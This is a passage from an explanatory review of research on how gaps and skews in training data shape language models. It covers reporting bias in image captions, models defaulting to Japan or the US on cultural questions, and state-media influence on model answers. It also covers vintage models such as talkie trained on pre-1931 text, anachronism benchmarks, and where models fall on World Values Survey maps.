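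Larger models did better on colours. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 and Google's PaLM and concluded that very large models can overcome some reporting bias from text alone. Events are more difficult. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that impossible events hardly ever appear in text, so models correctly treat them as improbable. Likely and unlikely events both appear, and how often people write about an event is a poor guide to whether it is likely.

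### Do pictures fill the gap?

A photograph of bananas shows their colour even if nobody mentions it, and models trained on images as well as text have done better on visual facts such as colour. But these models learn to connect pictures with words from captions, and the people who write captions can also leave out obvious details.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, looked for four kinds of information in LAION-2B, a collection of image captions from the web. They estimated that 1.7% of captions gave a count of something visible, 0.2% described what came before or after the scene, 0.1% described where one thing was relative to another, and 0.1% mentioned something absent. For example, people caption a photo "at the game today!" without counting the 37 people in it.

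The team then tested OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on LAION, with multiple-choice questions about pictures. Models of every size chose the right spatial description only 26% to 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On captions containing "not", they scored 12% to 13%, well below chance, because they tended to ignore the word. Across 32 models that differed in size and amount of training data, scale substantially improved only counting.

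Adding captions translated from other languages lowered the score on three of the four tests. More languages can help a model learn about more countries, but they don't help with things that speakers of every language leave out. Asking people for the missing information does help. When the researchers gave annotators the ordinary instructions from an older caption dataset, 2 of 100 captions mentioned something absent, compared with 52 when they explicitly asked for such information. In a separate experiment, they finetuned a model on data in which 39% of examples involved counting. Its counting score rose to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after finetuning on the same amount of ordinary data, in which about 7% of examples involved counting.

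Commercial models did much better, although the ones in the study are now old. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 98% on spatial questions and 65% on negation, where people score about 100%. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's training data, so we can't tell whether it did better because of scale or because the company collected the missing descriptions. These tests also measure how well a model interprets pictures, which isn't quite the same as what it has learned about the world.

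Even a model that detects visual evidence may not use it. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) tested vision-language models on a word-completion task. Adding more of the visual cues to the accompanying text helped the models register the evidence in the picture, but their expectations from language reduced the benefit when they chose the final word. Larger models have largely learned simple facts such as the colour of a banana, and images help further, but neither model size nor images reliably make up for what captions leave out.

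### The country a model picks

Many questions about culture have a different answer in every country, so a model has to choose a country if the user doesn't name one. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 such questions, including "What traditional dances exist?", and translated them into 24 languages. They asked eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2, to choose a place and answer briefly. Another model identified the countries the answers referred to, with 98% accuracy on a sample of 264.

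The models mostly picked a country where the language of the question is official. They did so in 43% of answers for Command R and up to 78% for GPT-4o mini. The share was highest in languages with little text online, reaching 83% in Assamese, compared with 31% in English. The models also named a wider range of countries when the question was in a language with more text in Common Crawl (rank correlation of 0.84).

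Among other countries, Japan had the most mentions, with 13,261, followed by the United States with 9,518 and India with 3,940. Japan led in five models and the United States in two, and the two countries tied in Gemini.

This way of counting favours Japan, because the study treats the United States as a home country for English questions and leaves American examples in those answers out of the ranking. Japan got 2,893 of its mentions from English questions. Without the English and Japanese questions, Japan's lead narrows to 10,368 mentions against 8,782 for the United States, and each country leads in 11 of the remaining 22 languages. The models clearly prefer these two countries over others, but the evidence that they prefer Japan to the United States is much weaker than the title suggests. Still, Japan appeared in about 27% of answers to English questions, though it has about 1.5% of the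 world's population.

The skew towards a few countries seems to come more from later training than from pretraining text, although English-language writers may explain Japanese customs more often than their own. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared base models with their finished versions, and the base models spread their answers more evenly across countries in 11 of 12 pairs. For OLMo 2, whose intermediate stages are public, most of the change came when developers finetuned the model on example answers. Evenness fell from 0.84 to 0.63 in the smaller version and from 0.77 to 0.65 in the larger one, on a scale where 1 means that every country comes up equally often. Most finished models named more countries in total but gave a larger share of their answers to a few. The comparison covers only English, and base models needed a reworded prompt, which might explain some of the difference.

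These answers can all be true, since Japan does have traditional dances, but across thousands of answers people see a skewed selection of examples. The same tendency produces factual errors when the correct answer to a question depends on the country.

Childhood vaccination is a good example. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses, using the main languages of 59 countries without naming the country. The models gave the American age 65% to 78% of the time. This was often correct locally, because many countries follow the same timing as the United States. But where the local recommendation differed, the models still gave the American age 51% to 69% of the time.

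The models did somewhat better when a language's speakers were concentrated in one country. For countries where the local age differs from the American one, GPT-4o gave the local age about 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived there, and about 17% if 98% did. A parent could therefore ask in their own language and get another country's medical advice without realising it.

### Governments that write much of the record

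Waight and colleagues ran the vaccine test as a side project. They mainly studied whether governments that control their own media also influence language models. Their paper, published in *Nature* in May 2026, consists of six studies, most of them about China.

| Study | What the researchers did | Result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched 189 million Chinese documents in an open corpus for state-coordinated text | 1.64% matched, rising to 3–24% for documents about political leaders and institutions | Descriptive |
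| 2 | Gave commercial models the first half of 1,000 phrases typical of state-coordinated text | Models completed 3% to almost 10% of them | Descriptive |
| 3 | Trained an open model further on state-scripted news | After 6,400 articles, its answers were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time | Causal |
| 4 | Asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | Human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75% of the time | Causal for the prompt's language, correlational for state media |
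| 5 | Repeated study 4 with real users' questions | Chinese answers were again more favourable, in all four models | As in study 4 |
| 6 | Compared answers in English and the local language for 37 other countries | Local-language answers were more favourable to governments where the press is less free | Correlational |

In study 1, state-coordinated text consisted of about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. The researchers counted a web document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. Human coders checked pairs that barely met this threshold and judged that 86% to 95% involved copying. The researchers found 12 times as many matches for state-coordinated text as for a similarly sized set of Chinese Wikipedia pages.

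Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the text had spread to other parts of the web, usually as passages within longer pages. A developer who blocked all of those sites would therefore miss most of the text.

The makers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so Study 2 had to test indirectly whether it includes state-coordinated text. If a model can finish a distinctive 20-word phrase from its first ten words, the phrase probably appeared many times in its training data. The models completed state-coordinated phrases at least as often as phrases common on the Chinese web in general. This shows that their training data included state-coordinated text, but not that the text changed their answers.

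Study 3 is the only one of the six that changed a model's training data. The researchers used Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose original training data included very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on scripted news, other state-controlled news or general Chinese web text. The other news articles matched the scripted ones in topic, year and length. The researchers then trained all the copies in the same way to follow English instructions. All three kinds of text made answers to Chinese questions more favourable to China's government, but scripted news had the largest effect. The effect also appeared in Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese, and more weakly in Korean.

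One of the journal's referees objected that a commercial model is trained on state text mixed with neutral and critical text, while this model was trained on it in concentrated form. The authors replied that state-coordinated text is not a small fraction of the text on the topics that matter most, as study 1 had shown, but they accepted that the experiment can't reproduce commercial training. The scripted articles were also added late in training, when new text tends to have more influence. So the 80% figure shows that this kind of text can shift a model's answers, but not how far it has shifted ChatGPT's.

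Studies 4 and 5 used commercial models. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which had come from a Chinese prompt. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable 53% of the time, close to chance. On questions about China, with a language model as judge, the Chinese-prompted answer was chosen between 69% of the time (for Claude Sonnet) and 88% (for Claude Opus). In both the Claude and GPT families, the larger model showed the bigger gap. Developers can also add national preferences after pretraining, but the American companies that made these models have no obvious reason to favour Beijing.

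Study 6 is the best evidence against a more innocent explanation, that people everywhere write more kindly about their country in their own language. It covers countries that contain at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, so that one government has most of the influence over the text. Where the press is freest, answers in the local language were about as favourable as answers in English, or less so. The pattern mostly held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English, and when they measured press freedom in other ways. It was much weaker for questions about individual leaders. When the researchers repeated the comparison with newer models, they found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how favourable the local-language answers were.

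Countries without a free press also differ from others in wealth, in how much people write online and in what they dare to write. State control causes this self-censorship too, but learning from self-censored text isn't the same as learning from propaganda. None of the studies comparing languages measured accuracy, so a more favourable answer in Chinese could mean that the Chinese answer is too kind, that the English one is too harsh, or both.

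State media also reaches AI models more easily because it is usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers and block AI companies' crawlers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American advocacy think tank, reports in *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026) that chatbots that search the web often send users to state outlets because prominent Western ones are behind paywalls. So live search doesn't necessarily correct what a model learned in training.

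### Repeating a source or allowing for it

A model can learn to imitate state newspapers without being misled by them, just as a historian can imitate a propaganda leaflet without believing it. The problem begins when the model answers a user's plain question as the newspapers would.

Comparing Chinese and English answers indirectly tests whether models account for the sources behind each language. A model that does should describe China's government in much the same way in both languages. The models in study 4 described it differently. Some of the difference might come from adapting to the reader, but that doesn't help a reader who wants information.

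In study 3, training on scripted articles changed the model's factual claims as well as its tone. The original Llama 2 answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it called China a democratic country. The model had little basis for discounting the articles because nothing in the training text marked them as scripted. Adding web addresses to documents, as some developers have tried, would help only a little because so few copies of the scripted articles come from official sites.

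A person who finds the same unusual sentence on a hundred websites may suspect that they all copied it from somewhere, and Gordon and Van Durme suggested counting only distinct mentions for a similar reason. Training usually gives repeated text more weight instead, since models are more likely to memorise phrases that they see more often. Removing duplicate documents, as had already been done for the corpus in study 1, doesn't solve this because pages that share only a few passages aren't duplicates.

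The best evidence that models can go beyond a skewed record is still the work on colours, where very large models gave an object's typical colour even when text mentions another more often. But nobody tries to hide the colours of ordinary objects, and plenty of indirect evidence points to the right answer. State-scripted news is consistent by design, and censors remove much of what would contradict it. Krestnikov's experiments with consistent errors suggest that this kind of skew is harder for models to overcome.

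Models sometimes connect a claim with its source. In the vaccine test, Waight and colleagues noticed that some answers cited the country's health ministry even though the prompt hadn't asked for a source. A user can check a citation like that, but it doesn't show that the model would trust the claim less if the source were unreliable. Researchers could test that directly by training two copies of a model on the same claims, one with reliable sources attached and the other with unreliable ones, and then asking both about the claims without mentioning the sources.

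## What does a model know if it has read only one era?

Nobody can list everything that a web crawl leaves out, so it is hard to tell which of a modern model's mistakes come from gaps in its data. Some researchers therefore train models from scratch on text from before a chosen year. Everything that happened afterwards falls into a support gap that starts at a known date, and anyone can look up what the model is missing. These vintage models also allow tests of foresight. Asking a modern model to forecast the First World War from 1913 proves little, because its training text describes how the war began and ended. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

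The model talkie learned from English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931. Its developers know of no larger vintage model. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training text stops before the First World War, and mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models by economic historians with several cutoff years. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a much smaller model trained on classical Chinese.

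| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on version | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 | 1 billion | 1.28 billion characters |

Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but in mid-September their website still described it as forthcoming. For now, the project's Hugging Face page, talkie-lm, offers a base model, a version post-trained for conversation, and a matching model trained on web text.

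### Building a model of one era

The English projects date most of their texts by the year in a library catalogue. This works for books but can fail for journals, because the catalogue may give the year the series began. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and traced both to later volumes of publications that started before 1913.

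Open collections of old Chinese texts don't give dates, so Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This rule assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. The resulting corpus contained almost nothing from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644, but it had thousands of mentions of emperors' reigns after 1840. When Liu gave the model a list of Qing reign names ending with the one current in 1840, the model's most likely continuation was the name of the next reign.

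For the second attempt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified 9,643 books using their titles, categories, lengths and first 160 characters. Rules then removed books and paragraphs that mentioned later reigns or modern scholars. Liu also searched the remaining text for signs of later writing that the rules hadn't used. One medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor, and at least four whole books may date from after 1840. This suggests that other projects would find more leaks if they searched with criteria their filters hadn't used.

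Even a correctly dated book can contain a modern introduction, footnotes or a library stamp. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise anachronistic word sequences and used it to filter out documents. Luo and colleagues used rules to delete library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details.

Old text also has to be transcribed from paper, and conventional scanning software makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text, so the training data no longer comes from only one era.

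The last step is post-training. Ordinary example conversations would teach the model modern facts and modern ideas about how an assistant should behave, so Levine and colleagues instead extracted questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers to further prompts, and trained talkie towards the answers Claude preferred. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round used selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues accept that this influence from 2026 models made talkie's behaviour less authentic to 1930. An earlier version, for example, answered in listicles after this kind of training.

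TypewriterLM's post-training was stricter. Apart from common function words such as "the", every word in an example answer had to appear in the historical passage it came from. This keeps modern words such as "television" out of the answers. But modern models still helped choose which answers were good enough, and Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples.

### What talkie can and can't do

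To see how talkie responds to the years after its cutoff, Levine and colleagues gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how improbable it found them. The measure, bits per byte, is

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_t \log_2 P(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\text{number of bytes in the text}}$$

A token with a probability of one half under the model adds one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand adds about ten. Dividing the total by the length in bytes (roughly, the number of characters in English text) allows comparisons between descriptions of different lengths and between models that split text into tokens differently. Even an extra 0.1 bits per byte makes a 100-character description about a thousand times less probable.

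Talkie's surprise increased for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Later events might just be harder to predict from a short description, so checking this requires a comparison with a model trained on text about the whole period. Luo and colleagues made this comparison using 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines for 1700 to 2025. Surprise increased around the cutoff for vintage models but stayed flat or fell slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model.

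The rise does come from missing text, but it reflects ignorance of both what will happen and which names later text will use. A model could give a high probability to another European war and a low one to the name Eisenhower, so the curves are weak evidence of how well a model can forecast.

The web-trained twin has the same design as talkie and was trained with the same amount of computation. It scored higher on average on standard tests, though the two were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that bad scans and a different mix of subjects account for much of the rest. The comparison therefore shows the effect of replacing web pages with old printed matter, which includes more than the change of era.

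A test's wording can also make vintage models look less capable than they are. Luo and colleagues took HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how everyday situations continue, and removed questions that needed modern knowledge. This barely changed most models' scores. They then had Claude rewrite 2,048 of the remaining questions in the style of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Talkie scored about the same in either style. Some of what looks like missing common sense in TypewriterLM is unfamiliarity with modern prose, and Qwen3-4B has similar trouble with 1800s prose.

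Computer programming is a more demanding test of what a model can do beyond the period it was trained on, since nothing in talkie's intended training text describes a digital computer. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models a few Python programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. Larger models solved more problems, but all of them solved far fewer than models trained on the web. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Although this is far simpler than working out general relativity, it suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation.

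### Where the window really ends

Surprise curves can show roughly where a model's knowledge stops, but they miss small leaks of later information. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with the question of who was president of the United States in 1936. Talkie answered Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws, though it dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act to 1935 instead of 1933. The released version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

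Luo and colleagues tested for such leaks by asking models to explain historical events and say when they happened. The post-trained talkie fully answered 34.5% of questions about events before its cutoff and none of the 1,025 about later events. Under a looser standard that didn't require the right year, it answered 0.9% of the questions about later events. The better of the two post-trained TypewriterLMs fully answered 6.2% of questions about events before its cutoff and 0.1% of questions about later events.

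These leakage rates are only partly reassuring. If a model can recall just 6% of the events it was supposed to read about, it would probably also fail to recall most events that had leaked in. Talkie is a better test because it recalls more, but it never got full marks for a later event, even though its makers know it learned about some of them. Leaks too rare to show up in such a test could still ruin an experiment on whether a model can rediscover a particular invention.

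Models also know less than expected about the years just before their cutoff. Liu studied this with a year-by-year history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927. Lüshi-1840 hadn't read this work, but it had read many of the sources behind the earlier parts. Some passages are harder to predict than others, so Liu divided Lüshi-1840's prediction error on each one by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B. This ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, with a 95% interval of 1.33 to 1.44. For general-purpose modern models, the corresponding figure was about 1.00.

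The increase was already under way in the 1820s, well before the intended cutoff. The court records that supplied much of the Qing material end in 1820, because officials didn't compile the next reign's records until 1856. To check whether this gap explained the early increase, Liu trained smaller models with and without later court records and books. Adding them lowered the figure from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models began to differ in the 1820s, when the additional records start.

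Biographies have a similar delay. Educated men in imperial China had a courtesy name, a second name used in adulthood. Choosing among four options, Lüshi-1840 picked the right courtesy name for 82% of people who had died before 1800, but for only 43% of 40 people born between 1760 and 1800. The second group were adults well before 1840, but most biographies appear after their subjects die. For the same reason, training data probably has less about the years just before any cutoff. This should apply to modern models too, though the web records events much faster than Qing officials did.

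### Do vintage models have the values of their time?

Levine, Luo and Liu all warn that their models can express views that readers today will find offensive, but they don't measure how often this happens. *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, reports that Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack found serious methodological and historical distortions in talkie. Its headline calls the model exclusionary, racist and sexist. One would expect some racist answers from a model trained on 1920s newspapers. Individual answers can't show whether talkie is more or less prejudiced than people were at the time.

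The closest thing to a measurement is a psychology experiment. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) adapted 12 moral questions from American opinion surveys into unfinished sentences, on subjects such as contraception, the death penalty and whether a married woman should take a job if her husband can support her. They had talkie and GPT-5.5 complete each sentence 25 times, then chose one typical answer from each model. The two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 questions. Talkie, for instance, called interracial marriage unsuccessful, saying that racial differences disturb the harmony of a marriage.

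The researchers picked contested subjects, some of them because public opinion had moved a long way, so ten out of 12 doesn't mean that the models disagree on most moral questions. GPT-5.5 often declined to take a side, and the researchers had to force it to choose. The two models also differ in much more than their training period. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with talkie's web-trained twin would have been cleaner.

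The paper also compares talkie's answers with the oldest available polls. On the eight Gallup questions, talkie agreed with majority opinion on five. Someone flipping a coin for each question would do at least as well 36% of the time. The polls date from 1936 to 1969, so a disagreement could mean either that talkie misrepresents its period or that opinion had changed by the time Gallup asked. It is also unclear how much modern influence the answers contain, because the paper describes talkie as having no instruction tuning in one place and as instruction-tuned in another.

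Talkie's default values on some contested subjects clearly differ from those of a modern assistant and sound old-fashioned, but nobody has yet shown that they match the opinions of people in 1930.

They might not match even if the training had worked perfectly. As Yakura and colleagues point out, not everyone in the past could write, publish and have their texts preserved, so surviving text over-represents literate people and those with ties to institutions. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library collections, and it leans towards American publications. Liu had to leave out 825 books that couldn't be dated, which under-represents genres that librarians documented poorly. The selection problem from earlier chapters is even harder to correct here, because no one can interview the people who left no records.

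Users may overlook that talkie learned mostly from the people of its era who got into print. In the main experiment, 240 people in Britain and the United States talked to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predicted its moral judgements. Before and after, they rated from 1 to 7 how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5. Talking to talkie lowered people's opinion of a whole generation, though the researchers measured the change only minutes later, so it may not have lasted.

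### Asking a modern model to speak for the past

Training a vintage model is expensive, and most people who want a Victorian opinion will ask a modern chatbot for one. Talkie's moral judgements are its default values, whereas a modern model asked to answer as someone from 1914 has to estimate what people then would have said. Later knowledge, attitudes or style can get into its answer, making it anachronistic.

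In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had GPT-4o continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A separate model trained to estimate when prose was written placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o 20 examples of period prose instead of one didn't help. GPT-1914, a tiny vintage model with 774 million parameters, matched the period's style far better but wrote less coherently.

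Finetuning worked better than prompting. After training on about 2,000 passages from the period, GPT-4o mini produced continuations that the dating model could hardly distinguish from real ones by date. People were harder to fool. In a second experiment, expert readers tried to pick the real period answer from four answers to the same question. If the answers had been equally convincing, readers would have chosen each source about 25% of the time.

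| Source of the answer | Share of readers' choices |
|---|---|
| Real text from 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini, finetuned on period text | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% |

GPT-4o is now an old model. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark by some of the same researchers, has 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as a history of Indian education published in 1922 by an Indian nationalist. Some questions ask for a missing phrase or sentence, and others ask for a passage that a particular kind of writer might have written.

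The benchmark can test a model in two ways. The first checks whether the model gives the authentic answer a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic alternatives. This requires access to the model's probabilities, so the researchers used it only for open models. In the second, the model writes its own answer, and Claude compares it with real and fake ones.

| Model | Prefers the authentic answer (missing text) | Score for its own answers (missing text) | Score for its own passages |
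|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base model | 39.5% | 1.5 | 12.6 |
| talkie, post-trained | 37.4% | 6.3 | 32.9 |
| talkie's web-trained twin | 18.2% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 35.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | not reported | 91.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not reported | 93.0 | 71.4 |

Talkie was the best of the open models at recognising authentic answers, well ahead of its twin. Part of this lead comes from style, because in longer answers a model trained on the web may give modern wording a higher probability regardless of content. But when the models had to write, talkie was much worse than the newest commercial models. It often struggled to follow the instructions, which reflects its size and post-training more than its knowledge of the period.

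The scale for written passages sets the average for real period text at 90, and even the best models score well below that. Differences between models' scores also affect readers' preferences less than they might appear to. According to Underwood and colleagues, each 10-point difference in score makes a reader about 5 percentage points more likely to prefer the higher-scoring model's answer. By that rule, readers would choose GPT-5.6's answer over talkie's about 70% of the time.

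The newest models adapt their prose to the kind of writer and the date they are given, rather than just sounding old-fashioned. When the researchers shuffled the contexts, so that a question about one kind of writer came with the description of another, GPT-5.4's score for passages fell from 68 to 54. GPT-6 Astra's prose usually reads as if it were written within four years of the requested date. Talkie's prose tends to sound about 13 years too late, probably because more of its training text comes from the later decades.

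The modern models err by exaggerating whatever makes the past seem strange. In their nineteenth-century dialogue, characters say "thee" and "thou" where real speakers wouldn't have, and women are implausibly pious. The models that Eriksson and colleagues tested made the opposite mistake with living societies and understated the differences. The modern models plausibly exaggerate the past because a request for a Victorian voice brings out what later writers found remarkable about Victorians, much as reporting bias would predict, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

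Finetuning GPT-4.1 on period text raised its score for passages from 44 to 54 and made its style much harder to distinguish from human writing, but lowered its score for supplying missing text from 66 to 39.

Modern models seem to have learned more about the past than their writing shows. When Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models their own weak answers next to authentic ones, the models picked the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time. The researchers suggest that convincing historical chatbots may come sooner from models that review their own drafts than from models trained without any modern text. Such a chatbot could be very useful in a classroom, but it would still have been trained on text about later events, so it couldn't replace a vintage model in a test of foresight.

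## Whose values do models express, and whose do they misjudge?

Researchers can check a model's picture of living societies much more thoroughly than its picture of 1914, because survey teams regularly question people today. Many use the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about religion, politics, family and morals since the 1980s. Some researchers give a model the survey questions directly and look for the countries whose people answer most similarly, which measures the model's default values. Others ask the model how people in a named country would answer, which measures its value estimates. Researchers need to test both, because a model could express Western values and still predict accurately how most Egyptians would answer.

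### How a model gets a place on the map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the survey into a map with two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, gender equality and political participation. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience to authority, to secular ones.

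*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten indicators behind the map. Eight are single questions, on happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, and whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified. The other two are indices, one based on which two of four national goals a person puts first, and the other on whether the person wants children to learn independence and determination, or obedience and religious faith.

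Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, rebuilt the map from the answers of 88 countries. For each indicator $j$ they took a country's average answer, subtracted the average over all countries and divided by the standard deviation. This gives a standardised score $z_j$ and stops a ten-point question from outweighing a four-point one. They then combined the ten scores:

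$$\text{PC}_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j z_j$$

A standard technique, principal component analysis, chooses the weights $w_j$ that spread the countries out as widely as possible. A second set of weights does the same for the remaining variation. Rescaling the two resulting scores gives the map coordinates, $x = 1.81\,\text{PC}_1 + 0.38$ and $y = 1.61\,\text{PC}_2 - 0.01$. Nguyen and Ahmad place a model on the map by using its ten answers in place of a country's averages.

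Placing a model on a map of countries treats one respondent as if it were a country. When asked to rate how justifiable homosexuality is from 1 to 10, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models always answered 10. Many people would do the same, but a country's average can't reach 10 if anyone there gives a lower rating. A model can therefore be farther out on the map than any country while answering much as many individuals do, and the distances between models may be more like distances between people than between countries.

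### Western, but scattered

This line of research grew quickly in 2023, when Santurkar and colleagues found that language models' opinions disproportionately matched those of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people. However, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, note that two OpenAI models in that study looked liberal on most subjects but conservative on religion. Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers with those of people in many countries, using questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. According to Nguyen and Ahmad, that study found gaps between the models' and people's answers even when the prompt told a model to answer as someone from a particular country.

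The third early study, "Which Humans?" by Atari and colleagues, treated ChatGPT as an extra country in a dataset of 94,278 people from 65 nations. MacAndrew (2026) reports in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* that ChatGPT fell within the Western group and was closest to Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The result hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions into Spanish or tried newer models. In 2024, Tao and colleagues found that five GPT models fell near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

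Later tests cover many more developers. When The Economist gave 25 models the World Values Survey in 2026, most landed in the self-expression half of the map, but they were widely spread. GPT-4o was close to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, while R1 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the traditional-secular axis. Grok was far from the other models, on the traditional side.

Nguyen and Ahmad found much the same. They tested 12 models, most of them small, and could place ten of them on the map. The table gives the positions of eight, averaged over ten neutrally worded prompts.

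| Model | Developer's country | Survival to self-expression | Traditional to secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 |

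All ten models fell on the self-expression side of the map. But the largest distance between two models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-3B, is 7.1 map units, and two sizes of Qwen2.5 are 4.8 units apart. GPT-4o is 0.5 units from Yi-6B, a Chinese model, and 3.1 from the smaller GPT-4o-mini. So the company or country that made a model is a poor guide to its position, and a phrase like "the values of AI" hides a lot of variation.

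"Western" also describes the cluster better than "American" does. ChatGPT's nearest neighbours in "Which Humans?" didn't include the United States, which fits what Eriksson and colleagues found for everyday norms.

### Chinese and American models

China's government requires Chinese models to embody socialist values, so they are a good test of whether developers can move a model away from the Western cluster. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys. One had 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. The other was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate how well 36 statements about morality describe them. They asked every question 20 times in each condition and compared the average ratings with those of individual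 Chinese and American respondents, about 5,200 people for the first survey and 1,000 for the second.

They first rescaled each respondent's ratings to have an average of zero, because some people give higher ratings to everything. Then they calculated the cosine similarity between a model's ratings $a$ and a person's ratings $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

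After the rescaling, this equals an ordinary correlation. It shows whether the model and the person rank the acts in a similar order, but not how permissive each is overall.

The models resembled the American respondents more than the Chinese ones on both surveys. On the World Values Survey questions, their average similarity to the Americans was 0.30 higher, and the gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese-made models. Similarity rose by about 0.04, far too little to close the gap, when the language of the prompt matched the respondent's nationality or when the prompt gave the model that nationality.

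Some of the difference comes from a few subjects. The models and the Americans judged homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less justifiable. Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than American models. On the moral questionnaire, the models and the Americans rated statements about compassion and avoiding harm especially highly. Removing these statements shrank the gap by about a third. Haslett and colleagues suggest that English training text, training on the output of American models and later training for harmlessness all contribute, but they couldn't inspect any company's data.

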